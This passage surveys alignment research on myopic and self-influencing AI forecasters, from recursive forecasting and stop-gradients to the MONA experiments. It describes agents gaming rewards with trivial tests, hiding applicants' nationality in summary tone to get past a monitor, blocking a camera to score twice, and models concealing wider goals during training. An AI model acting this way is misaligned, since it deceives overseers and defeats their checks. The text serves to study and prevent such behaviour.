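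He suggested either giving the agent better priors, which some training methods might already produce, or changing its decision theory. Xu and Hubinger had sketched a "dumb decision theory", whose followers would always defect against their copies, break deals with agents elsewhere in time, ignore counterfactual muggings and never doubt which instance they are. They should also never turn themselves into anything smarter. Ordinary CDT fails this last requirement, since a CDT agent can gain by adopting a theory that honors such deals. Xu and Hubinger also mention having the agent plan only for the world it considers most probable. The agent would then ignore a 1% chance of a simulator, but it would also ignore every other unlikely possibility, including ones the charity might want a warning about.

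### Recursive forecasting

The proposals so far try to keep a model's predictions of itself from causing trouble, but *Recursive forecasting*, an April 2026 Redwood Research proposal by Arun, uses them as a tool. Its hypothetical example is Requiem, a myopic fitness-seeker, meaning a model that mainly seeks something like reward in the near term. Requiem's one-month forecasts are excellent because training checked them against events. Its three-month forecasts are polished but wrong. Nobody could wait three months during training to check them, so a reward model graded them immediately, and Requiem learned to write answers that scored well.

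To get an honest forecast in August of an election in November, the developers ask for a chain of short ones:

1. On August 7, the model predicts what it will predict on September 7 about its October forecast.
2. On September 7, it predicts its October 7 forecast. The developers score the August answer against this one.
3. On October 7, it predicts the election, and this settles the September score.
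4. On November 7, the result settles the October score.

The model is rewarded for each answer within about a month. In October, it does best by forecasting the election honestly. In September, it therefore does best by predicting that honest October forecast, and in August by predicting September's answer. Under squared error, the best prediction of a later estimate is its expected value. If the model expects in August that it will say 0.7 in September with probability one half and 0.5 otherwise, it should say 0.6, which is also its current estimate of the outcome. It can't gain by predicting that a later copy will make a mistake if that copy can also recognize the mistake, because the copy then has a reason to avoid it.

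Arun points out the resemblance to temporal difference learning, a reinforcement learning method that trains each estimate toward the next one:

*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + α[*r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)].

Here *V*(*s*) is the August forecast, *V*(*s*′) is the September forecast, α sets the step size, the immediate reward *r* is 0 and the discount factor γ is 1. The update moves the August forecast toward the September forecast and keeps the September forecast fixed, as a stop-gradient would. Temporal difference learning is used to make a model a better forecaster, while recursive forecasting is meant to draw out an ability the model already has, possibly just by explaining the scoring to it.

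The chain needs a real outcome at the end, since otherwise the copies could agree on any number. The developers must still control the reward when that outcome arrives, and the measurement must be free of tampering. Suppose the developers ask which auditing technique best catches misaligned models, and they judge this on test models they have built themselves. The forecaster will favor a technique that does well on those test models, whether or not it would catch a truly misaligned model. The model also has to believe that the developers will carry out the scoring as described, so they need a record of keeping such promises. The method does not work on a short-sighted model that wants something other than reward, such as the user's approval.

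If the last forecast in the chain is a self-fulfilling prophecy, the earlier forecasts repeat it. Suppose the charity publishes only the last forecast before its appeal. In October the best-scoring report is 1.0, so in September the model correctly predicts a report of 1.0, and in August it does the same. The two earlier forecasts get perfect scores for predicting a false certainty. Arun mentions LCDT and counterfactual worlds as possible remedies, but says they have their own problems and would need adapting. He also warns against training another system to get good forecasts, because that system might learn to corrupt the eventual measurement.

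Arun is unsure how serious collusion between the copies would be. One form it could take is underreacting to news. Suppose the September estimate is 0.5 and news will move the honest October estimate to 0.3 or 0.7 with equal probability. If both copies are honest, the September copy's expected loss is 0.04 and the October copy's is 0.21. If the October copy reports only half of the change, 0.4 or 0.6, the September copy's expected loss drops to 0.01 and the October copy's rises to 0.22, so the total falls from 0.25 to 0.23. An October copy that minimizes only its own expected loss would report the full change. One that is unsure which of the two scores it will receive, or that expects other copies to lower its loss in the same way, would underreact.

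Small biases can also add up. Suppose the model likes optimistic forecasts and gets a bonus of 0.04*p*, in its own estimation, for reporting *p*. If it expects the next value in the chain to be μ on average, it maximizes

−(*p* − μ)² + 0.04*p*,

which gives *p* = μ + 0.02. For an event with a true chance of 0.50, the October copy says 0.52. The September copy knows this and adds its own 0.02, and August's report is 0.56. Three steps have shifted the forecast by 0.06.

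Arun notes that the bias grows linearly under squared error and exponentially under the logarithmic score. Under the logarithmic score, each step adds 0.04*p*(1 − *p*), so a small probability grows by about 4% of its value per step. This growth starts slowly and eventually levels off. With the same bonus, three steps raise a 1% chance to about 1.1% under the logarithmic score and to 7% under squared error.

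Some errors enter once and don't compound. If the model can't forecast elections well, each earlier copy predicts the same poor October forecast and adds nothing to the error. Arun expects training to correct compounding errors quickly, because every biased step leaves a visible gap between one forecast and the next. The speed depends on how much real news arrives between forecasts. If unbiased forecasts typically move by 0.2 in a month, developers would need about 400 questions before an average gap of 0.02 was two standard errors from zero.

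## What training rewards: arguments about myopia by default

Developers can't write a restriction such as LCDT directly into a neural network. They choose a training procedure and get whatever predictor it produces. Demski argued in his essay on partial agency that supervised learning, a very common procedure, already discourages a model from giving up accuracy on one answer to make later answers easier.

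### Sacrifices that training doesn't repay

Suppose again that the charity's model can add 0.01 to this week's expected loss and so lower next week's by 0.05. Let *a*, between 0 and 1, be how strongly the model leans toward doing this. If last week's lean was *b*, this week's expected loss is

0.25 + 0.01*a* − 0.05*b*.

A model that always leans the same way has *a* = *b* and a loss of 0.25 − 0.04*a*, so its long-run loss is lowest when it makes the full sacrifice every week. But each week, gradient descent computes only how that week's loss would change if the model's current parameters were slightly different, with the question and the outcome held fixed. Last week's lean is already part of the question, so it is held fixed too. The slope is therefore +0.01, and training pushes *a* down every week until it reaches zero.

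When a sacrifice creates an easy question, the reward for answering it well strengthens whatever parts of the network produced the answer, whether or not they helped make the question easy. Demski uses the term "parasites" for the parts that only collect the benefit. They gain as much as the manipulative part does without sacrificing the 0.01, so they outgrow that part.

Demski points out a gap in the argument. If one part of the network both makes the sacrifice and exploits it, and no other part can exploit it, that part is rewarded for the manipulation. He thought this would be fragile for ordinary patterns. It is more likely for an inner optimizer, a learned component that plans toward its own goal, because few other parts would model its plan well enough to exploit the sacrifice.

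One reader suggested that the effect often comes from the usual assumption that training examples are independent. Demski replied that it also appears in Solomonoff induction, an idealized learner that makes no such assumption and weights every computable hypothesis by simplicity and past accuracy. If a manipulative hypothesis loses 0.01 on the logarithmic score every week, a parasite's weight relative to it grows by about 1% a week. A parasite that starts with a thousandth of the manipulator's weight catches up in about 690 weeks, and by then the manipulator no longer controls the forecast that people read.

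### Which algorithms contain a stop-gradient

None of this applies to the charity's original problem, where the report changes the outcome it is scored on. Treutlein and Hudson show that the result in that case depends on how the algorithm turns a score into an update.

In ordinary supervised training, the model reports *p*, the appeal ends with *y* = 1 or *y* = 0, and the algorithm differentiates (*p* − *y*)² with respect to *p*. The algorithm treats *y* as a recorded number, which has the effect of a stop-gradient even if nobody meant to include one. The slope is therefore 2(*p* − *y*), which leaves out the donors' reaction. For the charity, this slope averages *p* − 0.6, so the report moves to 0.6.

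A policy-gradient algorithm, the basic kind of reinforcement learning, has the model draw its report at random and makes the draws that scored well more likely. Suppose the model reports 0.65 in some weeks and 0.75 in others. Donors react to each report, and the expected loss is 0.235 for 0.65 and 0.225 for 0.75. Training therefore favors 0.75, and the report climbs to 1.0. The supervised update would have moved it down from the same starting point. An algorithm that learns a value for every possible report has the same problem. It learns that 0.6 loses 0.24 on average and 1.0 loses 0.20, so it picks 1.0.

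Whether reinforcement learning has this effect depends on which quantity the algorithm varies. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a method in which the model gives each option a probability and draws one option according to those probabilities. Its reward is 1 minus the drawn option's probability if that option was right, and the negative of that probability if it was wrong. On average, the resulting update is exactly half the ordinary gradient of the Brier score. If the charity publishes the probability itself, the random draw is only between "success" and "failure". The algorithm never tries a different report, so it can't reward the model for how donors would have reacted to one, and the published probability settles at 0.6.

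Something similar can happen in GRPO, a policy-gradient method that draws several answers to the same question and reinforces those that beat the group's average. *FutureWorld* (2026) uses it to train forecasting agents on real events, with the negative Brier score as the reward. Suppose the charity's model draws 0.65 and 0.75 for a single appeal, and the charity publishes one of them at random. The chance of success becomes 0.625 if it publishes 0.65, and 0.675 if it publishes 0.75. Either way, 0.65 is closer, so training lowers the report. The published forecast makes the outcome easier or harder to predict, but this affects every answer in the group, so comparing them nearly cancels the effect.

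| How training produces its update | Where the charity's report ends |
|---|---|
| Differentiates the score of a recorded outcome | 0.6 |
| Draws an option and publishes the probability | 0.6 |
| Compares several reports against one shared outcome | About 0.6 |
| Compares reports that each had their own outcome | 1.0 |
| Learns a value for each report | 1.0 |

Treutlein and Hudson also mention decoupled approval, a reinforcement-learning method that independently chooses which action to take and which action to ask an overseer about. The update then can't reward an action for swaying the overseer. Decoupled approval could provide a stop-gradient when the score isn't directly differentiable.

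### Selection over whole models

The word "episode" can mislead here because it has two meanings. Carlsmith's *Two concepts of an "episode"* (2023) distinguishes the intuitive episode, a natural unit such as one chess game, from the incentivized episode, the period over which training actively penalizes a model for failing to optimize. In his example, each day an agent can either take 1 for itself or give 10 to the next day's agent. If the incentivized episode is one day, training teaches the agent to take the 1.

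Simple policy gradients do teach the agent to take rather than give. Carlsmith was unsure why they wouldn't also reinforce whatever the agent happens to do on a day that goes better than expected, which would often be a day after a gift. They do reinforce it, but a gift adds 10 to the next day's reward whether the agent then gives or takes, so the effect cancels on average and taking still earns 1 more than giving. A learned table of values is less reliable because its average for giving may come mostly from days that followed gifts, which can make giving look better than it is.

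The larger exception is any procedure that compares whole models by their performance over many episodes. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though it weren't there, and revealed if the learner would come to exploit it given enough capacity and training. Their main example of an algorithm that can reveal an incentive is population-based training, which trains several models side by side, periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth, and varies the copies' settings.

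In the charity example, a model that never sacrifices has a weekly loss of 0.25, and one that always does has a loss of 0.21. Gradient descent slowly reduces the tendency to sacrifice, but population-based training copies the second model's parameters because its loss is lower. Parasites can't prevent this if each model has its own copy of the environment, because no other model is there to benefit from the sacrifice. Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which moves models between environments so that a different model benefits from the sacrifice, in effect bringing the parasites back.

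Developers can create this kind of selection without noticing. Suppose they train ten forecasters by the supervised method, all of which end up reporting close to 0.6 with small errors, and release the one with the lowest loss on published appeals. A forecaster that reports 0.65 has a loss 0.01 lower than one that reports 0.55, so with enough data they choose the forecaster with the highest report. If they train the next ten from the winner and repeat the process often enough, this selection can work against the stop-gradient. Treutlein and Hudson make the same point about a search over hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) that judges each setting by its accumulated loss. Carlsmith expects such outer loops to exert much less pressure than gradient descent in many cases.

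A training algorithm can favor models that make later episodes easier, even if it evaluates only the current episode. In the discussion under Dai's essay on counterfactual oracles, a reader named Ofer described a procedure that replaces all of a model's parameters with random ones whenever it fails an episode and otherwise leaves them unchanged. Suppose an honest model succeeds in 90% of episodes, so it lasts ten episodes on average. A manipulative model succeeds only 80% of the time in its first episode but 99% of the time afterwards, because it has made the later episodes easier, so it lasts 81 episodes on average. If random parameters yield the two kinds equally often, the manipulative kind will be running 89% of the time.

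Dai had to simulate the procedure in his head to see this, and he asked for a general test. Another commenter answered that there is no mechanical test, and that for each procedure one has to ask whether a model that raises rewards in future episodes is more likely to emerge. Ofer later decided that his argument doesn't apply to gradient descent, though he still thought it applied to evolutionary algorithms. Demski doubted that it applied even to those in very long runs, since a mutation could remove the useful trait near the end.

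*Non-myopia stories* (2023) describes an outer loop that selects models for collecting stamps over many days, but it is unclear what kind of model this selection produces. One reader expected a model that repeats whatever brought in stamps before. Another replied that a model able to plan ahead would outperform that one and replace it.

### What historical data leave open

In the examples so far, some predictions in the training data influenced outcomes. Rubi and Johannes consider an oracle that learns only from an archive of past events that its own answers never affected. Suppose the archive holds appeals for which nobody published a forecast, and half of them succeeded. A consequence-blind model, a model that looks for fixed points and a model that minimizes its expected loss by any means will all report 0.5 and have a loss of 0.25. A larger archive of the same kind can't distinguish them,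 but on the first forecast that the charity publishes, they will report 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0 respectively.

This also limits Demski's argument. The gradient removes a tendency to sacrifice only if the model has chances to sacrifice during training and is penalized for taking them. Training on an archive gives it no such chances. In the discussion of *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, one author accordingly said that myopia was more likely than not to appear by default, but that "there is no gradient pushing towards it".

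When the training data fit an honest model and a score-maximizing model equally well, the outcome depends on which kind the training process tends to find first. Rubi and Johannes think honest reporting has an edge because it is simpler. Both models have to estimate the probability of the event. The honest model then reports its estimate, while the score-maximizing model also calculates which report will score best. Under a proper scoring rule, and when the report doesn't influence the event, this extra calculation always returns the original estimate, so it doesn't improve the score.

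Hubinger took nearly the opposite view in his reply to Demski. He argued that ignoring some of one's influence is mathematically odd, so a model that optimizes through every channel may be simpler. Demski answered that if training penalizes manipulation, manipulators eventually lose however simple they are, though he accepted that they might turn up in practice. That answer doesn't apply to training on an archive, where nothing penalizes manipulators. The simplicity argument also favors the honest model over the one that reports 1.0, but it doesn't determine whether the honest model's belief should be 0.5 or 0.6.

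Training on archives also doesn't test whether an oracle tries to give its best estimate at the time or tries to make its answer turn out right in hindsight. The two kinds of oracle behave identically until they can act after forecasting. If the charity then puts the oracle in charge of the payment page, the second kind has a reason to make its old forecast come true.

A model may also learn a time horizon that extends past the current episode. Dai argued that gradient descent should shorten the horizon, because some parameter probably controls how far ahead the model looks, and caring about later episodes reduces accuracy in this one. Hubinger pointed out that reinforcement learning usually discounts rewards between steps within an episode, then abruptly ignores everything after the episode ends. A model has little reason to learn that cutoff if its episodes never affect each other. With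 a discount factor of 0.99 per step and fifty steps per episode, a model that kept discounting past the end would give the first reward of the next episode about 60% of full weight. Dai replied that a counterfactual oracle answers in a single step, so designers could set its discount factor to zero. That removes the learned discount, but not the other ways a model could acquire a long horizon.

### The recorded loss and the intended loss

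Dai first assumed that a counterfactual oracle's score was safe if a simple program computed the distance between a locked-away answer and an independent label. Alex Turner objected that this program runs on a physical machine, which the oracle's output can affect. If the machine's only defense is that it is hard to hack, the operators are still running a system that looks for ways to hack it.

Another commenter answered that gradient descent wouldn't train the oracle to do this. Gradient descent adjusts a model according to how its output compares with the label, so an oracle that overwrote its own loss with zero would merely stop receiving updates. Dai agreed, but added that a model that cares about the true distance and one that cares about the number in memory behave identically in every episode without tampering. Training on such episodes can't select between them, so developers would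 have to look inside the model to find out which one they had.

Hubinger doubted that training would often produce the second kind. He expected models to learn goals that are simple to state in terms of their inputs, much as evolution gave animals an aversion to pain rather than a wish to spread their DNA. A goal about a location in memory requires a detailed understanding of the computer. Dai replied that with varied enough data and enough training, the exact goal would fit better than the simpler ones.

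Labelling errors support that reply only slightly, because although only a model that predicts the record can allow for them, doing so barely reduces its loss. If the record is wrong about 1% of events that are certain to happen, the expected loss is 0.0100 for reporting 1.0 and 0.0099 for reporting 0.99, which allows for the errors. Another reader thought the goal could also shift after training. As an oracle improved its picture of the world, it would learn that the correct answer and the stored answer always match, and its goal might move from one to the other.

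*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) distinguishes the reward in the log files from the reward that reinforcement learning actually uses. Training reinforces tampering with the reward in use, but not tampering with the log alone, because changing the log leaves the model's updates the same.

### Language models before and after reinforcement learning

Pretraining, a language model's first training on text that people have already written, is the clearest large-scale case of consequence-blind training. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* notes two limits to its benefits. The model will be miscalibrated wherever its predictions affect events, and it can still write like a person who seeks power, because such people appear in the data. The pursuit of power then belongs to the character rather than the predictor, but this distinction doesn't protect someone who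 acts on the text.

Text from earlier models complicates this. Suppose a previous model published forecasts of 0.5 for many appeals, 55% of them succeeded, and the records are now on the web. A new model that trains on these records learns to forecast 0.55. Training still doesn't reward it for steering outcomes, since the records are fixed before training starts. But unlike the old archive, they include cases where a model's forecast affected the result. A model that recognizes itself in such text has to predict something that depends on its own behavior, and according to the essay, it is unclear what the model should then output. Filtering out model-written text may not prevent this, because a model's own writing drifts away from human writing as it goes on, and the model may detect the difference.

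Reinforcement learning on whole responses removes myopia within a response, because it rewards early tokens for their effect on later ones. Suppose a model writes a quiz question and then answers it. People write hard questions 70% of the time, and the model answers 60% of hard questions and 90% of easy ones correctly. Pretraining teaches the model to write hard questions 70% of the time, because it learns to answer questions that people wrote, and its own choice of question doesn't affect which answers it has to predict. If reinforcement learning then gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the model does best by writing only easy questions, which raises its success rate from 69% to 90%.

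Whether a trained forecaster can raise its score by influencing the world still depends on its data. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains models on questions that have already resolved and adds up their scores over several forecast dates. Under a strictly proper score, only a model whose forecast matches the true probability on every date reaches the highest total. This result requires that forecasts can't change the outcomes, which is guaranteed when the questions have already resolved. *FutureWorld* instead waits for real events. Its forecasts have no influence as long as nobody acts on them, but a public forecaster that kept learning this way would run into the charity's problem, and its exact update rule would then matter. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) recommends that researchers report which actions receive credit during training, which is most of what one needs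 to know to tell whether a procedure contains a stop-gradient.

### Models that seek reward

Some recent work assumes that a model has come to want reward itself and asks how much of it the model cares about. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, which may be less than a transcript or may span several. A model could care about the whole episode, or only about the return to its present action:

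*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

Language models are usually trained with a single reward at the end and no discounting, so every action has the same return and the two models act alike. We therefore can't tell from their behavior in training which one has been produced. The difference would matter later, since a model that cares about one action at a time would find it harder to carry out a long plan against its developers.

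A model might instead want reward for every instance that shares its weights. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* (2026) suggests that pretraining could encourage this, because people write about an AI as one thing with one name. Whether reinforcement learning corrects this depends on whether episodes interact. Suppose developers reward a model, in a separate episode, for confessing that it cheated on an earlier task. A model that cares about all its instances may hide the cheating so that developers don't fix the loophole, and it then loses the reward for confessing. Training therefore pushes against the wider goal, as Demski's argument predicts. If episodes are isolated, as they mostly are at present, training puts almost no pressure on that goal.

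To keep a wider goal, a capable model could also avoid the correction by acting during training as if it cared only about the current episode. Gradient descent then has nothing to correct, because the model never sacrifices reward in the current episode. Among these kinds of reward-seeker in the near future, the post tentatively gives 55% to models that care only about the current episode, 25% to models that hide a wider goal and 20% to models that have one and don't hide it. Even the most likely kind is a poor result for a forecaster, because a model that wants the best score on the current question reports 1.0 to the charity.

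### Training that never sees consequences

Bengio and colleagues try to close these routes at once. Their "Scientist AI" predictor learns from a fixed dataset and never from the consequences of its deployed answers. Under this design, developers couldn't even use those consequences to choose between saved versions, for example by releasing whichever of ten forecasters did best on published appeals.

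The design also addresses the gap in historical data. Developers would stage small situations in which a published prediction changes an outcome, record the results, and train the model to predict what would happen if a given number were published. The charity's predictor could then learn that publishing 0.6 leads to a chance of 0.6 and publishing 1.0 leads to a chance of 0.8, without being rewarded for preferring either number.

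One sufficient way to arrange this splits the objective in two:

*J* = *J*_past(*Q*_past; *D*) + *J*_future(*Q*_future; sg(*Q*_past)).

Here *D* is the dataset, *Q*_past contains the model's explanations of it, *Q*_future contains its predictions of what comes next, and sg is a stop-gradient. The predictions use the explanations but can't change them. The model's theory of how donors behave therefore has to come from the records, and training can't replace it with one that would make future appeals easier to forecast.

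Bengio and colleagues add a probabilistic argument because none of this shows that training will find an honest predictor. Among models with about the same training loss, let *R* be the largest share that would be dangerous before training favors some over others, and let *C* be the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. The chance of ending up with a dangerous model is then at most *C* × *R*. For example, if one model in a billion is dangerous and training raises the share at most a thousandfold, the chance is at most one in a million.

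*R* is plausibly tiny for the harms Bengio and colleagues have in mind, which require many coordinated errors across many questions. A single false certainty about a charity appeal requires no such coordination, and a model disposed to report 1.0 may not be rare. They assume that *C* is also small, arguing that it should be because no training signal points toward dangerous models. But Hubinger suggests that goal-directed models may be easier to find, in which case *C* could be large without any such signal. Bengio and colleagues also say that outsiders could hardly check from a model's behavior alone whether its training had met their formal condition.

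## Experiments on myopia in trained models

Most experiments on myopia test a model's time horizon by checking whether it gives up reward now to gain more later. Very few let an answer change the event it predicts, so most can't show whether a trained predictor would report 1.0 to the charity. The exceptions are tiny, such as Armstrong and O'Rourke's network for 26 companies and the toy environment in *Joint Scoring Rules*. Nobody appears to have published an experiment with a trained LCDT agent.

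### A sacrifice that pays one step later

In 2020, Krueger and colleagues built two "unit tests", named after the small checks programmers run on single pieces of code. They made the tests so simple that a learner able to detect an incentive would almost certainly act on it.

In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers that average zero, so its best prediction for each is 0. If it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 at the next step. This adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and reduces the next step's by the variance of the first number, so it lowers the total whenever that variance is above 0.25.

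The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting raises a learner's current reward by 0.5 but lowers its reward at the next step by 1. A learner that always defects averages −0.5 per step, compared with 0 for one that always cooperates. A myopic learner still defects because it considers only the current reward, so a learner passes the test by defecting.

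Learners almost always passed with ordinary gradient training, which used a discount factor of zero in the second test. Many failed when the researchers added population-based training, which copies the best performers over the worst. Larger populations and more frequent copying led to more failures.

Learners failed even when the algorithm compared them after every step, so a longer horizon can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues point out that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a step ago and is now collecting the benefit. In a population of five cooperators, for example, each learner earns 0. If one switches to defecting, it earns 0.5 and the algorithm copies it over another learner. At the next step the copy earns 0.5, but the original defector earns −0.5. After that both earn −0.5, and within a few steps the algorithm replaces them with cooperators.

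Q-learning, which keeps a running value for each action, showed the same confusion. With a discount factor of zero and no population, 10 of 30 runs settled into cooperating most of the time. But the researchers had given the learner one false memory of defecting after a defection and set its previous move to "cooperated". Without this contrived start, every run learned to defect. So a discount factor of zero doesn't guarantee short-sighted behavior, but the experiment doesn't suggest that Q-learning often fails this way.

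Context swapping, which gives the benefit of one learner's sacrifice to another, reduced cooperation to nearly the ordinary level, except in small populations with very frequent copying, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping prevented every failure in the Q-learning runs.

Context swapping didn't help in a larger simulation of a news service. Users grew more interested in whatever topics the service showed them, and they used it more if they liked its top article. Population-based training made the recommenders more accurate, but it also made users' interests change faster and further, and swapping barely affected this. Krueger and colleagues think swapping doesn't suit environments that grow different over time, because a learner swapped into another environment then faces users who need different recommendations. Population-based training increased the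 change in interests only when recommenders were more than 60% accurate, and it reduced the change when they were less accurate.

Both unit tests measure only whether a learner accepts a worse result now for a better one later. In neither test can a prediction affect the number it predicts, so a learner could pass both and still report 1.0 to the charity.

### Carrying the tests over to language models

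A later proposal was to use the prisoner's dilemma test to check whether pretraining makes language models consequence-blind. The test was designed for learning algorithms, so a trained model must first be given a goal. A prompt could explain the goal, but the result might depend on the wording. The alternative is to fine-tune the model on the test, rewarding it only for the current step. If the model still learned to cooperate with its future self, that would, according to the proposal, be fairly strong evidence that it was dangerous. A capable model might also recognize the test, since the original paper is probably in its training data.

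A model that isn't far-sighted might still cooperate by imitating the far-sighted people in its pretraining data. One suggested remedy is to run the test on material very unlike the training data, perhaps in an invented language, so that imitation can't explain the result. It would still be hard to confirm that the material was unfamiliar enough.

In 2022, two researchers tested OpenAI's InstructGPT models for what they called steering. Each prompt offered two statements, labelled A and B, and asked the model to pick one with equal probability. In the main test, one statement was friendly and the other was offensive or false. Since the letters are neutral, the researchers expected that only a model anticipating its later words would avoid the letter of the offensive or false statement. They tried more than 1,000 prompts. Three of the four InstructGPT models noticeably avoided that letter,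 compared with the original GPT-3 models and with prompts whose two statements were equally friendly or equally offensive.

The researchers then realized that a short-sighted model could do the same. The offensive statement was already in the prompt, beside its letter, so a model might have learned to avoid letters that appear near such text. Most of the InstructGPT models had also learned by imitating demonstrations and highly rated answers, rather than by reinforcement learning, which the researchers had assumed. The prompts combined only about 32 pairs of statements with about 25 templates, so they amounted to far fewer than 1,000 independent trials.

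The researchers planned a follow-up comparing prompts that required the model to repeat the whole statement with prompts that required only a letter. If the model avoided the offensive option more when it had to repeat the statement, that would suggest it was giving up accuracy on the letter to avoid the words after it. A critic doubted this inference too. If a prompt says that an assistant never says anything offensive, a model that predicts each token as well as it can will avoid any letter that such an assistant would have to follow with an insult. Fine-tuning could create the same expectation without the prompt.

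Showing that a model looks ahead is much easier than showing that it sacrifices accuracy on the current word to do better on later ones. One informal test gave GPT-3 a description of a fierce orange animal from India and had it continue the sentence "The animal in the cage is". GPT-3 favored "a" over "an", apparently because it predicted that "tiger" would come next. This is a prediction of its own later output, but it also helps the model get the current word right.

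The observer trained in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* is better evidence that models can learn to predict their own behavior, but it doesn't show whether a model would use such knowledge to make itself easier to predict. No one seems to have measured well whether current language models sacrifice reward in one episode to gain it in another. The steering test paper lists this as a future experiment and says it would be very surprising to see such behavior in GPT-3.

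### MONA

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough experiments on short-sighted training so far. Its method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is meant to prevent reward hacking, where an agent earns a high reward by doing something its designers don't want. It targets hacks that take several steps, none of which would be enough alone. For example, a programming agent might first write tests that are too easy and then write a bad program that passes them.

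Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action for the sum of its present and future rewards. A MONA agent chooses action *a* in situation *s* to maximize only

*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*),

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's approval. The overseer estimates how useful the action will be later, without waiting to see what happens. The agent can therefore learn a long plan, but only if the overseer sees the point of each step. Farquhar and colleagues use the path theorem from *Agent Incentives* to show that such an agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It does have an incentive to control the approval it is about to receive, so it may still learn to fool the overseer.

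They compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the first two, the agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash and each episode had two steps. Both methods used the same rewards there and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also reinforced the first step.

In one experiment, the agent received a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote a program. Another model graded the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered, and the agent earned a reward when its program passed them. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was exploiting the reward. Asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, MONA agents earned less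 training reward but did better on high-quality tests that the agents hadn't written.

In the loan application task, the agent summarized an application and then used only that summary to decide whether to grant the loan. A monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

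The ordinary agent scored above 0.4, although the monitor almost never caught it. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, so an English applicant got a more doubtful write-up than a Welsh applicant with identical finances. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's score dropped sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the change didn't affect its score. The researchers ran each method five times.

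In one experiment, the MONA team accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the ordinary agent still hid nationality. The team's update, *MONA three month later*, suggests that earlier safety training had made the model reluctant to mention nationality, so the monitor probably didn't cause the concealment.

**Blocking a camera.** The third environment is a grid of 16 squares where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but if the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push in a second one. Each box adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.01. Episodes last at most 50 steps, so the second box always adds more reward than the extra steps take away. An agent that planned only one step ahead, with approval from an overseer who wanted a single box, didn't learn to block the camera. Agents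 trained with longer horizons blocked it more often.

This environment also shows that MONA can remove a hack as well as keep an agent from discovering one. Farquhar and colleagues started one agent with a policy that always blocked the camera, and MONA trained it out of the habit about as fast as a new agent learned the task. In the language-model environments, by contrast, the results depended heavily on the model's initial behavior. *MONA three month later* reports that in early versions of the programming task the model hardly ever tried to hack, and both methods produced safe behavior. The researchers had also told Gemini to act as a bad programmer so that training would have room to improve it. The experiments therefore show that MONA can stop these hacks when they arise, but they don't show how often the hacks would arise in ordinary training.

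In a fourth environment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach them to collude by taking turns winning at very low prices. The agents did try this, sometimes using an opening bid of 0.0001 or 0.01 to signal how much they were willing to pay. But they always went back to bidding up to their limits, as MONA agents did, so there was no lasting collusion for MONA to prevent.

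### When approval depends on outcomes

MONA's overseer must not base approval on what actually happens after an action. Farquhar and colleagues broke this rule in the loan task to test its effect. They had a frozen model read each summary and make the decision, and they used the resulting reward as approval for the summary. Although the agent still optimized only one step, it soon learned again to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries, because the tone swayed the frozen model.

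This MONA result is the closest to the charity appeal, with the summary corresponding to the published report and the frozen model to the donors. A short horizon didn't help, because the agent's influence on another decision-maker counted toward its immediate reward. LCDT would cut this link if the frozen model were labelled as an agent.

MONA's short horizon would therefore not help the charity if each forecast and its score made up a single step. The approval rule could help if an overseer rated each forecast before any donor saw it and gave the highest approval to the one that looked most accurate. If she understands the donors, that forecast is 0.6. But if she runs a perfect simulation of the donors' reactions and approves whichever forecast scores best there, training again favors the false certainty of 1.0. *MONA three month later* warns for this reason against letting the overseer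 consult a highly accurate simulator or prediction market and then rate the outcome. However, an overseer without such a tool may not know that the answer is 0.6.

A direct test of the restriction would take fewer resources. Researchers could train a forecaster on an archive of past events, tell it that people will now act on its published forecasts, and see whether it reports a probability near 0.5, 0.6 or 1.0.

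### Follow-ups to MONA

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) checked the camera result against the original team's released data, then replaced the ideal overseer with a learned one made of two simple classifiers. One predicted whether an action was part of intended behavior, and the other predicted whether it was part of a hack. The agent's reward was the difference between their outputs.

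| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Pushes in one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with an ideal overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from the released data, so they confirm what the original runs found but do not replicate it. The third comes from a run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most settings only once. As Heath notes, an agent that usually fails at the task will usually fail at the hack too. He leaves open whether longer training would produce a competent agent or bring the hacking back.

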